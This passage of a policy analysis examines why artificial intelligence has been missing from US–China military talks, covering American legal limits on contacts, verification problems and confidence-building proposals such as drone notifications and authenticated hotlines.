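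Officers are supposed to carry out what the presidents have agreed, but there is no public sign that they have done so with the Lima statement. The military talks' fixed remit cannot fully explain this, since the presidents had already given their militaries a reason to discuss AI.

### American law, secrecy and other priorities

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1999, limits what the Pentagon may show the PLA. Conservatives had complained that Chinese officers were getting broad access to American warships, exercises and even manuals, as Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* recounts. Section 1201 of the act names 12 sensitive areas. AI is not among them, but several could cover it:

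- nuclear operations
- surveillance and reconnaissance operations
- joint warfighting experiments and other activities related to "a transformation in warfare"
- "other advanced capabilities of the Armed Forces"
- the release of classified or restricted information

The law prohibits a contact only if "inappropriate exposure" to one of the listed areas would create a national security risk. American officers could therefore explain the Pentagon's published AI principles, or discuss whom to call after a drone collision, without revealing how a weapon works. Demonstrating targeting software would be much harder to justify.

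The law also did not stop the Pentagon from twice asking for AI talks. American officials have pressed China to discuss nuclear weapons and space as well, even though the act names both nuclear and military space operations.

In *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military* (2015), Zhou Bo, then an honorary fellow at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, accused the Pentagon of applying the restrictions selectively. He wrote that it stressed the defense secretary's discretion when it wanted to learn about Chinese nuclear, space or cyber forces, but cited the law when the PLA asked about something the Pentagon preferred to hide. Zhou added that Chinese officers could use the law too, by reminding Americans that it made such discussions "inappropriate", though he gave no example of this happening. Still, the restrictions may have been more useful to the PLA as an excuse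 than effective in restraining the Pentagon.

Secrecy beyond what the law requires may matter more now than it did when Allen was at the Pentagon. The United States has since used AI in combat, and detailed talks could help the PLA learn from that experience. But this would explain caution about details better than the absence of the whole subject, since the Biden administration had openly promoted its principles for military AI.

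The agendas were also crowded with disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so a deputy assistant secretary might reasonably have postponed discussing AI. Officials familiar with earlier policy talks told The Washington Times that the two sides usually repeated well-known talking points and achieved little.

The Pentagon was paying attention to AI. In December 2024, Defense One quoted a report's description of the PLA's plans for "intelligentized warfare", in which militaries use AI at every level. But the Pentagon may have ranked AI below nuclear weapons, space and cyber, the subjects of Ratner's complaint that same month, especially since diplomats had already taken up AI. That could plausibly explain AI's absence from a single meeting, but it is a less convincing explanation for its absence from six maritime sessions and three rounds of policy talks, most of which lasted at least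 two days.

### What the public record could be missing

Allen's account is the best evidence that the public record is misleading. The Pentagon made two requests through official channels and was refused both times, and the public learned of this only because a former official wrote about it. The Pentagon could have asked again since 2023 without anyone outside government knowing.

Officers could also have discussed AI briefly, perhaps while reviewing an encounter with a drone. A sustained discussion would have been harder to conceal, and neither government had much reason to try. Beijing likes to appear responsible on military AI. In November 2021, the Global Times praised China's call at the United Nations to regulate it, and Allen thought such calls improved China's image without committing the PLA to anything. American officials also like to announce progress, as Bessent did after Shenzhen.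 If the two militaries had agreed on even a modest rule for AI, at least one government would probably have announced it.

Congress may have a fuller record than the public does. The 1999 act required the Pentagon to report each year on its contacts with the PLA, including the topics discussed and the questions Chinese participants asked. A complete list of those questions would be the best available way to check whether the PLA itself ever raised AI.

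### The case for letting officers discuss AI

Allen's main argument for military talks is that an American safety program cannot prevent a Chinese accident. For example, a Chinese warning system that uses AI might wrongly report an American surprise attack and lead China to launch what it thought was a counterattack. In 2021, a commission Congress created to study AI recommended that the Pentagon talk directly with the PLA about how AI affects crises.

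Some Chinese officers and officials have also wanted more rules. Zhou, who had criticized the American restrictions in 2015, was still a senior colonel in the PLA when he wrote in *The New York Times* in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need rules for space, cyberspace and AI. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, published similar appeals. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) describes AI as an increasingly indispensable part of the two countries' military relationship, which makes its absence from their military talks odd.

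Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler made the most specific case for using the existing channels, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They wanted the presidents to adopt principles for military AI and then order their militaries to work out the details in the revived talks. Officers could discuss what to do after an AI system launched a cyberattack on the wrong target, or after one country's autonomous ship hit the other's. Stokes and Remler thought military AI was easier to discuss than civilian AI, because both governments want to avoid accidental escalation, while their companies are competing for civilian AI markets.

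Trump and Xi may have taken the first of these steps in Shenzhen, if Bessent described their agreement correctly, but by early December there was no public sign that they had taken the second.

The sequence matters because Chinese officers need permission. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, made a similar point about the civilian talks, telling China Daily that a "green light from the top" in Beijing was important. A Chinese general acting on a Pentagon request would lack the protection that an order from Xi would give.

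### Whether anyone could check a promise

The strongest objection to putting AI in the military talks is that neither side could tell whether the other was keeping its promises. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied. He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

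The lack of data also makes it hard to decide which dangers to discuss. Sisson points out in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-related military crisis is. Governments could instead count the ways a system might fail, or start with the technology closest to use. Sisson argues that this uncertainty should not delay talks.

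Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, replied to Sisson with a more detailed account of the problem. Similar AI software may run on both civilian and military networks, and an outsider can rarely tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but that might also reveal weaknesses or help spies. Kahl nonetheless proposed several measures that he thought the two countries could explore. They differ greatly in how much the other side could check:

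| Kahl's proposal | What the other side could check | Existing channel that might suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the other side of exercises with drone swarms or other autonomous systems | Most of it, by watching the exercise | Briefings under the 2014 notification memorandum |
| Use standard procedures when an AI system has unintended effects | Whether a message arrives, but not whether it is complete | Crisis communications group |
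| Verify that official calls and texts are genuine and not AI fakes | Each call or text as it comes in | Defense telephone link |
| Exchange principles and procedures for testing, but not code | The documents, but not whether anyone follows them | Policy talks |
| Require a person to approve any use of weapons in routine encounters | Very little | Maritime talks |
| Do not use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems | Very little | Arms control consultations |

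Lewis's objection is much stronger against the last two proposals than against the first three. An officer can confirm that a phone call is real without understanding the other side's software, but a promise that a person will approve every shot depends on what happens inside a ship or a headquarters.

Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, saw a further weakness in promises of human control. In his reply to Sisson, he wrote that a person may be formally in charge of a system but have little opportunity to intervene. If an operator has three seconds to approve a target, the operator's government could truthfully say that a human was involved. Sun wanted each side to be able to show that its control was real, but doing so convincingly would require the openness that both militaries resist.

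Stokes and Remler acknowledged that China's poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 cybersecurity agreement, was another reason for doubt. They thought Washington could still talk with confidence, because it already had a policy on military AI and could promote responsible behavior without giving up capabilities.

### Whether talks would give too much away

American critics of military contacts have worried since the 1990s that the PLA learns more from them than the Pentagon does. AI makes the worry more serious, since knowing how a system fails can help an adversary defeat it. But talks can also provide information about the PLA. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quoted Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu argued that Washington needed dialogue to learn about China's successes, failures and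 vulnerabilities in AI, and even how to exploit them.

Chu was defending the government talks on AI safety, and her argument would be a poor way to persuade the PLA to join military talks. Chinese officials would have good reason to be cautious if their American counterparts openly treated the talks as a way to look for weaknesses. Xiao, also in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describes a related suspicion. Washington has expanded its definition of national security, tightened export controls and blacklisted Chinese companies, while openly aiming to win the AI race. A Chinese officer might reasonably wonder whether an American question about safety was also meant to help the US win.

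Kahl's idea of exchanging testing procedures without code would reduce the risk for both sides. But each would also learn less, because two militaries can have similar procedures and follow them very differently.

### Whether the channels could cope

The military channels might also be too fragile to take on a difficult new subject. The policy talks and theater commander calls are already infrequent. If the Pentagon insisted on discussing AI, Beijing could delay a meeting that both sides needed to manage more ordinary dangers. Beijing could also withhold discussion of AI the next time Washington sold arms to Taiwan.

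Freeman and McFarland do not discuss AI, but they similarly warn against expecting too much. They think talks on crisis communication help with routine contact and with repairing relations after a crisis, but they do not think Washington should rely on China to use the channels during a crisis. They recommend low-profile meetings and unofficial dialogues that Beijing is less likely to suspend.

Sun believed technical measures would remain fragile without political trust. He still proposed practical steps, including advance notice of AI deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. The militaries could begin with one of these and stop if it caused trouble.

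A text line might avoid some of the difficulties with telephone calls. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. For example, an American duty officer could report that a drone had lost its control link and was drifting toward a Chinese ship. His Chinese counterpart could then confirm receipt and leave any formal reply to his superiors.
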